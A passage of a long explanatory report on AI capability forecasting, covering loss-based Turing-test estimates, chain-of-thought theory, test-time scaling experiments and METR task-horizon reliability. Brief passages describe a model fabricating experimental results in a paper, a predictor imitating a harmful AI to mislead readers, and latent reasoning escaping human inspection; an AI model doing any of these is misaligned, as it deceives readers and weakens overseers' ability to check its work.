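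Nobody has measured *s* well. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to identify its source quickly and judge their own confidence accurately. Yuxi Liu roughly estimates *s* in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (2024) from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. The players guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time after 30 to 50 tokens, which puts *s* between 5 and 14 if the bot was GPT-4. But the game also used other models, and its players were not experts. Epoch AI polled its own staff and used the median answer, 53.

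The table combines these pieces, using the example's 95% threshold and Liu's formula for the lowest reducible loss achievable with a given amount of training computation under Hoffmann's law. The formula is 1070/*C*^0.154, where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations.

| Reducible loss (nats per token) | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens if *s* is 10 | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
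| 0.14 (Liu's estimate for GPT-4) | 21 | 210 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 0.0053 | 560 | 5,600, or one paper | About 3 × 10^34 |
| 0.001 | 2,900 | 29,000 | About 10^39 |

Under this law, doubling the length of text for which a model can pass as human takes about a hundred times the computation. Liu uses a threshold of 10 to 1 and finds that passing as human for a 4,000-word paper would take two billion times GPT-4's training computation and cost about 200 years of world GDP. He concludes that the first human-level system will not be a scaled-up GPT trained on lightly filtered text.

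Epoch AI applied the same framework and got a median date of 2029 for AI that transforms the economy. It assumed that algorithms and hardware would improve, and it lowered the computing requirement because the method gives an upper bound. It also raised the slowdown factor *s* from 10 to 53. The required computation falls with roughly the 6.5th power of *s*, so this change reduces it by a factor of about 50,000. Because the forecast is so sensitive to *s*, and the value of *s* came from a staff poll, it provides little evidence about dates.

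The irreducible loss is another weak point. Hoffmann's estimate of 1.69 has no error bars, yet to pass for the length of a paper in the table, a model must come within 0.0053 nats per token of the true entropy. If the true entropy were 1.68, a model with a loss of 1.69 would still be 0.01 nats per token above it. An ideal judge would identify that model in about 290 tokens, and a judge with an *s* of 10 would do so about halfway through a paper. Independent estimates of the entropy of English are far too coarse to check Hoffmann's figure. Most of the estimates Liu collects are near 0.8 bits per character, while the scaling law implies 0.54.

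### From a convincing manuscript to research

Even if a model's papers were indistinguishable from human ones, the model might not be able to do research. The assumption that indistinguishable work requires competence is more plausible for software. The *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example of a code repository that nobody could tell from an expert programmer's. There the code is the finished product, and a judge can run it. A paper on duplicate documents, however, reports the results of twelve training runs that took place outside the text. A model could write a table of plausible results without training anything. If the numbers looked like those in real papers, the text would contain no evidence against them, but the finding would still be worthless.

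Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, so the judge could in principle repeat the experiment. But the judge would then be using evidence from outside the text, so the loss on text would no longer predict how soon the judge would catch the model. An agent that can run the experiments avoids the fabrication problem, but its ability then depends on how well it chooses and carries out actions, which the Direct Approach doesn't measure.

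The slowdown factor weakens the assumption further. When a judge with an *s* of 10 is only just convinced by the end of a paper, an ideal judge would have found ten times the evidence needed. Much of that evidence may be harmless, such as a slight overuse of certain phrases, but some may be serious, such as a wrong sign in the main equation, and the average loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

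The training loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text written by a human, but when the model writes a paper, it continues its own text, including its own mistakes. Liu treats the two situations as equivalent when the model is already very close to human, which leaves the problem unsolved for models that aren't. Barnett and Besiroglu also assume that the statistics of language are stable over long stretches, while noting that the choice of a word can depend on words arbitrarily far back. Long research depends on such connections, as when a result on day 7 is meaningful only in light of a decision on day 3.

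### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

The Direct Approach concerns how closely a model's output resembles human text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the skill needed to predict human text is not capped at human level. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "15,347 = 103 × 149" only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that has read as far as the equals sign has to factorise 15,347 to predict the rest. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, anyone with a computer could still write the line easily, but no known method could predict the factors in a reasonable time.

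Predicting the results in a scientific paper can also be harder than reporting them. Researchers write the results section after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the outcome from the methods. If it could do this reliably for the study of duplicate documents, the researcher could skip the twelve training runs. Yudkowsky adds that people may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict as it goes, with limited computation for each token. Predicting human errors can also take more than human skill. An actress who knew someone well enough to foresee their mistakes could play them convincingly without being prone to the same mistakes.

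Yudkowsky claimed that predicting text is a harder task than being a human. Critics objected that this compares the difficulty of a task with a level of ability, since people also face tasks they don't perform perfectly. A later reviewer wrote that in the comments Yudkowsky had retreated to a weaker claim, that being human isn't enough to solve the prediction task. The weaker claim is sound, and it is enough to answer the argument that training must stop rewarding improvement at human level. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly observes that humans are also, in a sense, predictors of their next sensory input, so knowing what a system learned to predict doesn't tell us how capable it became.

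But a model won't necessarily improve just because training rewards improvement, and the reward for rare skills is tiny. Suppose one token in ten million is a digit of a difficult prime factor. Guessing such a digit at random gives a loss of 2.3 nats, so learning to factorise perfectly would reduce the average loss by only 0.00000023 nats. By Liu's estimate, GPT-4 could still reduce its loss by 0.14 nats, nearly all of it through other improvements. Some superhuman skills also need more computation than a model can do before predicting the next token.

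Models seem to predict text better than people do. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) lists as one of its points that human performance isn't an upper bound on model performance. GPT-3 appears to have predicted text better than people could in a 2022 experiment that Liu mentions but had not studied in detail. More specifically, pretrained models could tell a man's blog post from a woman's much better than people could. But GPT-3 was nowhere near human level at research, so a model that predicts text better than people can still do other work poorly.

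The two sides are partly talking about different things. A model that predicts perfectly will continue an ordinary human text at the same quality, mistakes included. It still has whatever abilities it learned in order to predict so well, but they may only show under the right prompt or after further training. In Greenblatt and colleagues' terms, a model can possess abilities beyond human level from pretraining but exhibit only human-level ability by default.

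### Averaging out individual mistakes

An imitator can give better output if it always gives its most likely answer. Suppose 100 players face the same chess position, which has one good move and six bad ones. Forty play the good move, and ten play each of the bad ones. A model that picks moves in the same proportions will be wrong 60% of the time, just as the players are. If it always plays the most common move, it will be right every time. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the model favours likely moves. At a temperature of one, it chooses moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities, and at lower temperatures it chooses the most likely move more often.

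Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this effect in *Transcendence* by training three chess models on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. At low temperature, the 1,000 and 1,300 models played at a rating of around 1,500, better than any player in their training data. The 1,500 model didn't clearly exceed the players it was trained on, apparently because its data was less varied. The training data didn't need labels for good moves, because the players' mistakes largely cancelled out.

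The method works only when people make different mistakes. If 60 of the 100 players had made the same blunder, the model would have played it every time and done worse than the players did on average. The gains are also modest, since a decent club player is rated 1,500 and the best humans are above 2,800. The best players share more of their errors, so combining their play helps less.

Averaging should help most on days 4 to 6 of the two-week study, when the researcher writes training code. Researchers make different mistakes in code, and most would get any particular line right. Averaging should help least on day 8, when the results have contradicted the hypothesis and most researchers would try something obvious. If only a few would think of the correct explanation, choosing the most common answer excludes it. An imitator could therefore become very reliable at routine steps but remain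 conventional at the steps that determine whether a study finds anything new.

### What finished text leaves out

People mostly publish the results of their thinking. The paper on duplicate documents would present the revised hypothesis as though it had been the plan from the start, with the second experiment in the main text and the first perhaps in an appendix. It would probably omit that the researcher suspected a bug, checked for one, found none and gave up the original idea. Training on such papers gives a model many examples of good hypotheses but few of someone deciding that a hypothesis has failed.

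A finished answer can leave out much of the reasoning behind it, as a small puzzle from *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* shows. Seven numbered cards lie in a circle. Four adjacent cards each have two neighbours with the same number, and the other three each have neighbours with different numbers. One answer is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. A person might find it by first trying all zeros, seeing that too many cards then have matching neighbours, and realising that the condition only links cards two places apart, which suggests an alternating pattern with one change. The seven digits include none of these steps. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed an answer at once and got it wrong. A version from that June wrote out some reasoning and was occasionally right. OpenAI's o3 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek also checked their conclusions and started again when they found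 a mistake.

According to *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, people are poor at long chains of explicit reasoning and manage hard problems by packing hundreds or thousands of earlier steps into a concept they can use in one step. A model learns these concepts from text. It can give a two-line proof in advanced algebra because the proof relies on ideas that people spent decades developing. Learning concepts this way helps a lot when they fit the problem, but it gives the model little practice at inventing new ones when they don't.

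Written text probably leaves out a larger share of the thinking behind long research than behind short questions. An explanation may contain most of the thinking that went into a one-minute question, while a paper may contain a few hours' worth from a year-long project. Training a model to predict finished papers does push it somewhat towards working out how the researchers reached their results, but the model can do little computation before each token. Some text partly records how people worked, such as software revision histories and discussions in which people correct each other, but it is more plentiful in programming than in most sciences.

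Developers can have models produce part of the missing record by writing out many attempts. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the habits found in the attempts that succeed. This takes the learning beyond imitation, at least where someone can tell which attempts succeeded.

### Asking for a better researcher's work

One might try to get better work from a pretrained model by prompting it with text that only a better researcher would continue. The prompt might say that what follows is by the most careful scientist in the field, who spent ten years on the problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines this idea at length, treating the model as a predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about the world and infers what sort of text would come next. But there are usually explanations for such a prompt other than that a better researcher wrote what follows.

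Suppose that of every 1,000 documents that open with such a claim, 900 are by ordinary authors who exaggerate, 80 are hoaxes or fiction, 19 are by outstanding researchers, and one is by an AI that is better than any human. Given only the claim, a good predictor will write like an ordinary author about 90% of the time. But suppose the document also has a first page so good that an outstanding researcher or the AI would write one like it half the time, and the others only once in a thousand times. There is then about an 87% chance that an outstanding researcher wrote the document and about a 5% chance that the AI did, so the predictor should write a much better paper from there than it would from the claim alone.

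If the page is better still, an AI becomes the most likely author. Suppose an outstanding researcher would write such a page once in a thousand times, the ordinary and fraudulent authors once in a million, and the AI still half the time. Then the probability that an AI wrote it is about 96%. Hubinger and colleagues think this is dangerous, because a model that predicts an AI with harmful aims may write what that AI would write, including text meant to mislead the reader. They therefore prefer to ask for work that humans could plausibly have produced. Asking for a century of work on a recent problem fails because no such work can exist yet, so the most likely source of such a text is fiction, an error or an AI.

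These figures are invented, but they suggest that conditioning works best for the best human work and perhaps slightly beyond it. The number of AI-written documents is also growing, which makes an AI author more likely at every level of quality. Someone also has to write the excellent first page, and if that takes an outstanding researcher, the prompt supplies some of the ability it was meant to draw out from the model.

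The model must also be capable of the work it predicts. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues that language models extrapolate from their training data in directions set by the prompt. This can look like advanced reasoning when the data clearly point to the answer, but it produces hallucinations (fluent but false statements) when the extrapolation is wrong. If that is right, a prompt about a scientist with ten years to spend can get the model to draw on the best relevant material it has learned. The prompt can't supply the results of ten years of experiments, and the model may make them up.

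## How models do serial computation

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, neural networks that pass their input through a stack of layers. Developers set the number of layers when they design the model, so a prompt can't give the model more computation before its next token, and a hard question goes through the same number of layers as an easy one. Models can still work through problems that need thousands of dependent steps, because they can write down partial results and read them back.

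### One pass through the layers

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. The model handles all the positions in its prompt at once, which suits graphics processors, but each layer needs the output of the layer below it. The result for position 1,000 in layer 5 can depend on position 999 in layer 4, which can depend on position 998 in layer 3, and so on down to the first layer. The number of layers therefore limits the longest chain of dependent operations in one pass through the model, however long the text is.

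Complexity theorists describe this limit using circuits built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A problem is in the class *TC0* if such circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. TC0 includes adding up a long list of numbers and multiplying two long numbers. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0.

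### Composing a long list of permutations

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. An instruction rearranges them by listing their old positions in the new order, so 2 1 3 4 5 swaps the first two cups. Each instruction is a *permutation*, and carrying out several in turn composes them.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | B A C D E |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | A C D E B |
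| 1 2 4 3 5 | A C E D B |

Anyone who keeps track of the cups can easily work out their order after a thousand instructions. But most theorists believe that no TC0 circuit can do this for instruction lists of every length. This limit applies only to five or more cups, because shortcuts are known for four or fewer.

With a chain of thought, the model can write out the row after every instruction. Each new row depends only on the previous row and one instruction. There are 120 possible rows and 120 possible instructions, so a single pass only has to produce the right result for one of 14,400 combinations. The model then reads the new row back in at its first layer, so all its layers are available for the next instruction. A thousand instructions take about a thousand such steps in sequence.

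Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task, generating up to 64 million examples for each. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five cups. Models that wrote out the intermediate rows could solve the task well. To test whether the rows helped only by giving the models more to learn from, Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the intermediate rows without reading their predictions back. These models mostly stayed at chance too, so the models needed to reuse their partial results.

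The same paper proves that a transformer can use *T* written steps to simulate any circuit with *T* gates. Each token it writes records the output of one gate. Attention fetches the earlier outputs that the next gate needs, and the small network computes that gate's output from them. This also explains why prompting a model to write a row of dots before its answer did not help in an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite. The dots took up as many tokens as a chain of thought but recorded no partial results.

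*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can do. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

| Written steps | If *n* is 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | Perhaps slightly more |
| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | The state of any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
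| Any fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of *n* |

A very short chain adds little because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. Ten steps with two options each give 1,024 chains. The circuit can check these side by side and keep the one whose steps are consistent. A thousand such steps give 2^1000 chains, which is far too many to check.

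For longer computations, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the transformer writes only what changed instead of copying the whole tape. To read a square on the tape, it looks back for the most recent change there. A researcher can use a notebook similarly, as long as the old entries remain available.

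### What the theorems assume

The claim that TC0 circuits can't track the cups rests on an unproven conjecture. The theorems also concern a fixed model and inputs that grow without limit, whereas a real model only has to handle inputs up to some length. Permutations can be merged in pairs, so a model could reduce a thousand instructions to 500, then 250, and finish in ten rounds. If each round took two layers, a model with 100 layers could in principle handle about a quadrillion instructions in one pass. If such a model fails on a thousand instructions, its number of layers is probably not the cause.

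The limit is more severe for problems that nobody knows how to shorten in this way. One example is finding the output of a circuit in which each gate depends on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues reserve the term "inherently serial" for problems like this, which are harder to speed up than tracking cups. They argue that school mathematics problems have a similar structure, since each sum may need the result of an earlier one. But a problem with eight dependent sums might fit within one pass through a deep model. The argument is stronger for a simulation or a long debugging session, where the number of dependent steps can exceed any fixed number of layers.

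The theorems about what chain of thought makes possible also depend on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's model uses idealised attention, which spreads evenly over some tokens and ignores the rest, and a slightly modified version of the step that rescales numbers between layers. It also uses more digits to store each number as the text grows. Li and colleagues keep the number of digits fixed, which is more realistic, but allow different weights (the model's adjustable numbers) for each input length.

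These theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find them. In the cup experiment, Li and colleagues designed the chains by hand, so the models didn't have to learn that writing down each row would help. In research, the model must also choose what to write down. On day 7 of the two-week study, nobody can tell it which intermediate results will lead to a better hypothesis. Developers train models to find useful chains for themselves mainly through reinforcement learning.

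### One long attempt or many short ones

A developer with a budget of 16,000 tokens could let a model write one chain of that length or sixteen separate chains of 1,000 tokens each. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) calls the first approach sequential scaling and the second parallel scaling. Parallel attempts finish sooner, but the developer then needs a way to choose among their answers.

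A majority vote goes wrong when many attempts share the same mistake, just as the chess model that always plays the most common move goes wrong when many players make the same mistake. A reliable check works better because it needs only one correct attempt. If the model gets the right answer in 30% of its attempts, sixteen independent attempts would include at least one correct answer 99.7% of the time. But if the solution takes 4,000 tokens of work in which each step depends on earlier ones, and each attempt is limited to fewer tokens than that, none of the sixteen will reach it, and neither a vote nor a check can help.

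*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment in which Gemma3 12B performed tasks that require many steps of execution. The model either wrote a chain of thought at each turn or produced many direct answers and took a vote, using the same number of tokens. Voting did only slightly better than a single direct answer. A larger model that answered directly did better than voting, and chain of thought did much better still.

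The results on mathematics are mixed. Liu and colleagues replot another team's data from four benchmarks, in which longer chains consistently beat majority voting for the same number of tokens. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) tested three families of openly available models and reports a similar advantage when each attempt refines the previous one. But the next two studies found cases where parallel attempts did better.

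### Making a model think for longer

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple way to make a model think for longer. The researchers trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 difficult questions with written-out reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Whenever the new model, also called s1, produced the marker that ends its reasoning, their software replaced the marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", reread the word after the "Wait" and found the third.

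On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, forced thinking raised the score from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17. Thirty problems are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Accuracy levelled off after about six forced continuations, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. On 198 doctoral-level science questions, the score rose from 56.6% to 59.6%.

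Muennighoff and colleagues also compared s1 with majority votes over as many as 64 attempts by the original model. Voting did not match s1's performance, which they take as support for sequential scaling. But s1 had extra training that the original model lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer chains. They then applied a parallel method to s1 itself, using a second model to score partial solutions and select which to continue. This scaled better than longer chains, partly because 12 of the 30 answers in the longest sequential setting overflowed the context window. The later s1.1 models combine forced thinking with both voting and this kind of search, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

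Simply comparing short chains with long ones can be misleading, because a chain may be long because the model made mistakes. When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled s1's answers until one fell under a length limit, looser limits gave lower accuracy. They suspect that the model had mostly started on the right track in the short chains, while the long ones contained mistakes and attempts to recover.

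Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed the "Wait" method further with three small models on three sets of mathematics problems. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average amount of thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell in the other tests. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, voting over separate attempts was up to 22% more accurate than forcing one attempt to continue.

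Their explanation is that forced thinking makes a model's answers more varied. In a simplified version, answers are points on a line, and the reward is highest at one point and falls off on either side. Let *d* be the distance from the model's average answer to the best one, and let *V* be the variance of the answers plus the width of the reward peak, also measured as a variance. The expected reward is

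exp(−*d*²/2*V*) / √(2π*V*)

If *d* is 3, the expected reward is 0.030 when *V* is 2, 0.081 when *V* is 9, and 0.038 when *V* is 101. More variety raises the expected reward at first because some answers land near the best one, but eventually lowers it because most land far away. The average answer never improves. If the average answer was already right (*d* is zero), more variety only lowers the expected reward.

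Ghosal and colleagues found that answers became more varied as they forced one of the models to think longer. This fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others. For example, repeatedly prompting a model to reconsider may make it abandon correct answers. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The study is good evidence against adding "Wait" indefinitely, but weaker evidence about models that learned in training when to stop thinking.

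These results are easier to reconcile if we assume that each problem needs a minimum number of steps that build on earlier ones. Until a chain is long enough to contain those steps, extra tokens are best used to lengthen it. After that, a second attempt is often more useful than rechecking the first. Competition problems have short answers and may need only a few thousand tokens, so separate attempts soon become competitive with a longer chain. In the two-week study, a thousand agents that all stopped on day 3 would have hypotheses but no results for choosing between them.

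### Reasoning in internal states

A model can also gain serial depth without writing anything. A *looped transformer* sends its internal numbers back through the same layers several times before it produces a token. With 20 layers and ten loops, it performs 200 layers of computation in sequence but stores the weights of only 20.

In theory, looping can be more efficient than writing. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that any deterministic computation chain of thought can do, looped transformers can do in the same number of iterations. When the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, looped transformers can do strictly more. A likely reason is that a looped model can update every position in each round. In the cup problem, it could merge a thousand permutations in pairs over about ten rounds, whereas the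 written method above needs a thousand rows. Internal states can also hold more information than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the internal state in Li and colleagues' small models, which consists of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, holds up to 8,192 bits.

The disadvantage of looped models is that people can't easily read their intermediate results. If a model writes out the wrong row after instruction 412, anyone can find the error and restart from there. In a looped model, the corresponding mistake is somewhere in thousands of numbers. A written chain is also an incomplete record, since much of the computation happens inside each pass, but any result the model carries forward only through its text has to appear there in some form. Replacing the text with internal states would remove that check. The loss would matter most in long research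 tasks, where a person may need to find an early mistake in days of work.

Models that depend on their own earlier internal state are also harder to train. A transformer learning from a finished text can process all the tokens at once because it already has the correct ones, but these models have to compute their states in order. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes this as close to the worst case for current hardware, which is built for parallel work, though it argues that the approach is worth exploring for tasks such as repeatedly improving code. Liu and colleagues add that training is often harder because errors in the training signal can grow as it passes back through many steps. They call for processors that do each step faster.

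Repeated passes don't always add serial depth. Diffusion models, which generate output by gradually removing noise, may use a thousand passes. Liu and colleagues prove that if each pass is within TC0, the whole process can only solve problems in TC0, even with unlimited passes. The proof assumes the model is well trained and the output doesn't grow more complex with the problem. In practice, one diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024.

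### Whether long chains could be enough

The theorems are the basis for an ambitious argument about general intelligence. If a long enough chain of thought can carry out any practical computation, then a transformer with the right weights could do any reasoning that research requires. Pretraining would supply quick, intuitive judgments, and further training would teach the model to combine them into deliberate thought. The model would not need every ability from the start, because it could reason its way to new ones or help train its successor. The argument is about what long chains make possible, not whether training will find the right weights or at what scale.

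One objection is that intelligence may consist of many distinct abilities, and current training methods might not produce all of them. Natural selection, like training, is a simple process, and it produced human minds with all their abilities, so a simple process can succeed. But evolution had far longer to search and a very different signal to learn from.

A more specific doubt is that models may rely on learned templates for solving problems. One template might be to try a small case, look for a pattern and then check it. More training could add longer and better templates, but the model would still get lost on problems that need more steps than its templates cover. On this view, people can keep adjusting their approach for as long as a problem takes. That may overstate people's ability, since they also get lost on long projects, and the difference could be one of degree.

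One proposed test would give a model increasing amounts of serial computation on research problems. Doubts about whether models can use very long serial computation productively would weaken considerably if the model kept solving harder problems, if serial computation helped much more than parallel computation, and if the model needed little or no extra human attention. The comparison with parallel computation matters because later steps in a long chain of thought don't necessarily build on earlier ones. A model could fill a billion tokens with a million unrelated proof attempts of a thousand tokens each, checking each one until it found a proof that worked. This would be a large parallel search run in sequence, and no idea would build on more than a thousand tokens of earlier work. Published chains of thought from models such as OpenAI's o1 look less mechanical than this, since they change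 approach and backtrack a good deal, but that doesn't show that the models would stay productive at a billion tokens.

Very long chains also take a lot of time and computation. At 100 tokens per second, a million tokens take just under three hours and a billion take 116 days. In a standard transformer, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so a chain ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much attention computation. Summarising or discarding old text reduces this computation but may lose a result the model needs later.

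By 2026, agents were processing far more text than the models in the forced-thinking experiments. The average BixBench3 attempt processed 102 million tokens, about 14,000 times the 7,320 thinking tokens that s1 used for its best competition score. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the agents' total probably counts the same text each time they reread it and includes output from the programs they ran. METR's rising time horizons are better evidence that useful chains of work have grown longer, because its longer tasks usually can't be split into independent pieces. But METR measures them in human hours, so its results don't show how many dependent steps a model took or whether a longer chain would have made the failed attempts succeed.

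## How errors accumulate over many steps

A longer chain of steps lets a model compute more, but each step is another chance to make a mistake, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. The length of task a model can finish therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes and how many it corrects.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. If we set this equal to a success rate *s* and solve for *n*, we get the longest task the model completes at that rate:

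*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With 99% accuracy per step, the model has even odds of finishing 69 steps. With 99.9%, it has even odds of finishing 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 22 | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 | 99% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* cites the talk's slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time. If every token counts as a step and 99.9% of tokens are right, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be free of mistakes about once in 22,000 attempts.

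In that paper, Sinha, Arun and colleagues draw a much more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. When accuracy is already high, a model has even odds of completing roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*) steps without an error, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% raises the number from 69 to 138 and then 277. On a benchmark of short questions, these gains of half a point and then a quarter of a point would look like slowing progress, even though the length of task doubled each time.

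LeCun is right that a fixed error rate makes failure almost certain on a long enough task. But the formula doesn't show that the error rate is fixed, and it assumes that models never repair their mistakes.

### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human working time instead of steps. It assumes a constant *hazard*, the chance of failing in the next minute if the agent has succeeded so far. The success rate on a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, or half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

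The model predicts the horizon at every other success rate from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of it. At the seven-month doubling time METR had then reported, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be about 22 months.

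Ord found that this curve fitted METR's first results roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He compared the curves by eye and called for a formal test. Given Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, and the difference is within the noise.

The prediction is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's original estimate of the model's 50% horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes, predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, but the prediction is also too high for other models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

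Success also falls more slowly on longer tasks than a constant error rate would predict. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Squaring that gives a predicted rate of 21% for tasks twice as long, but the measured rate was 35%. For March, the predicted rate was 5% and the measured rate was 13%.

### Tasks of the same length but different difficulty

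Some of the gap for Opus 4.5 could be noise. The lower end of METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes, which would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. METR's suite at the time had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. A few failures on very short tasks, perhaps because of faulty scoring, would also flatten the fitted curve and shorten the 80% horizon.

But even perfect measurements would show a gap if some tasks were harder than others of the same length. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but an agent's half-life is 20 hours on the easier half of tasks and 30 minutes on the harder half. Its overall 50% horizon is just under two hours, for which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 38 minutes. The true 80% horizon is 21 minutes, because the agent already fails many of the harder tasks at that length. At four hours, the agent succeeds 44%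 of the time, compared with the model's prediction of about 25%, because it still completes most of the easier tasks.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. A year later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he gave up the constant hazard for a different reason. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the success rate is

exp(−(*t*/*b*)^*a*)

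Here *b* sets the scale. The hazard is constant if *a* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *a* is below 1, and rises if *a* is above 1. Hamilton estimated *a* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If the hazard really falls within a task, an agent that gets through the early stages becomes less likely to fail later, perhaps because it has understood the task correctly.

This doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5 either. With *a* at 0.6, its 80% horizon should be about 44 minutes, but METR's estimate is 27 minutes, which would require an *a* of about 0.48. Ord expected a more human-like value and was puzzled that the estimate was close to those for other models. He also notes that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only one-twentieth as long. The length of task that agents can complete with 99% reliability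 is therefore unknown.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't show whether the hazard falls within a task. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, the same curve could come from tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards, provided the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish these cases. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar task of twice the length. In the example above, the agent succeeds at 93% of the two-hour tasks that suit it and 6% of those that don't. It would succeed twice at the same two-hour task 44% of the time, which is also its success rate on four-hour tasks. Succeeding once at the longer task would be more likely than succeeding twice at the shorter one if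 the hazard fell within a task, and less likely if it rose.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older data, the test pointed to a rising hazard for the five leading models. In the newer data, it pointed to a rising hazard for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The test can't show whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works or whether longer tasks are harder for agents per minute of human time.

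Differences in difficulty are the better-supported explanation for the flat curves. Zhao cites a finding that METR's repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites Jonas Moss, who found that allowing for differences in difficulty changes 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. Hamilton's curve may still predict success rates well, but it is weak evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

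Experimenters can avoid much of this ambiguity by varying the length of one kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did so with 10,664 agent runs. The *p*^*n* curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. How quickly success fell depended almost as much on the type of task as on the model.

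### Keeping a running total

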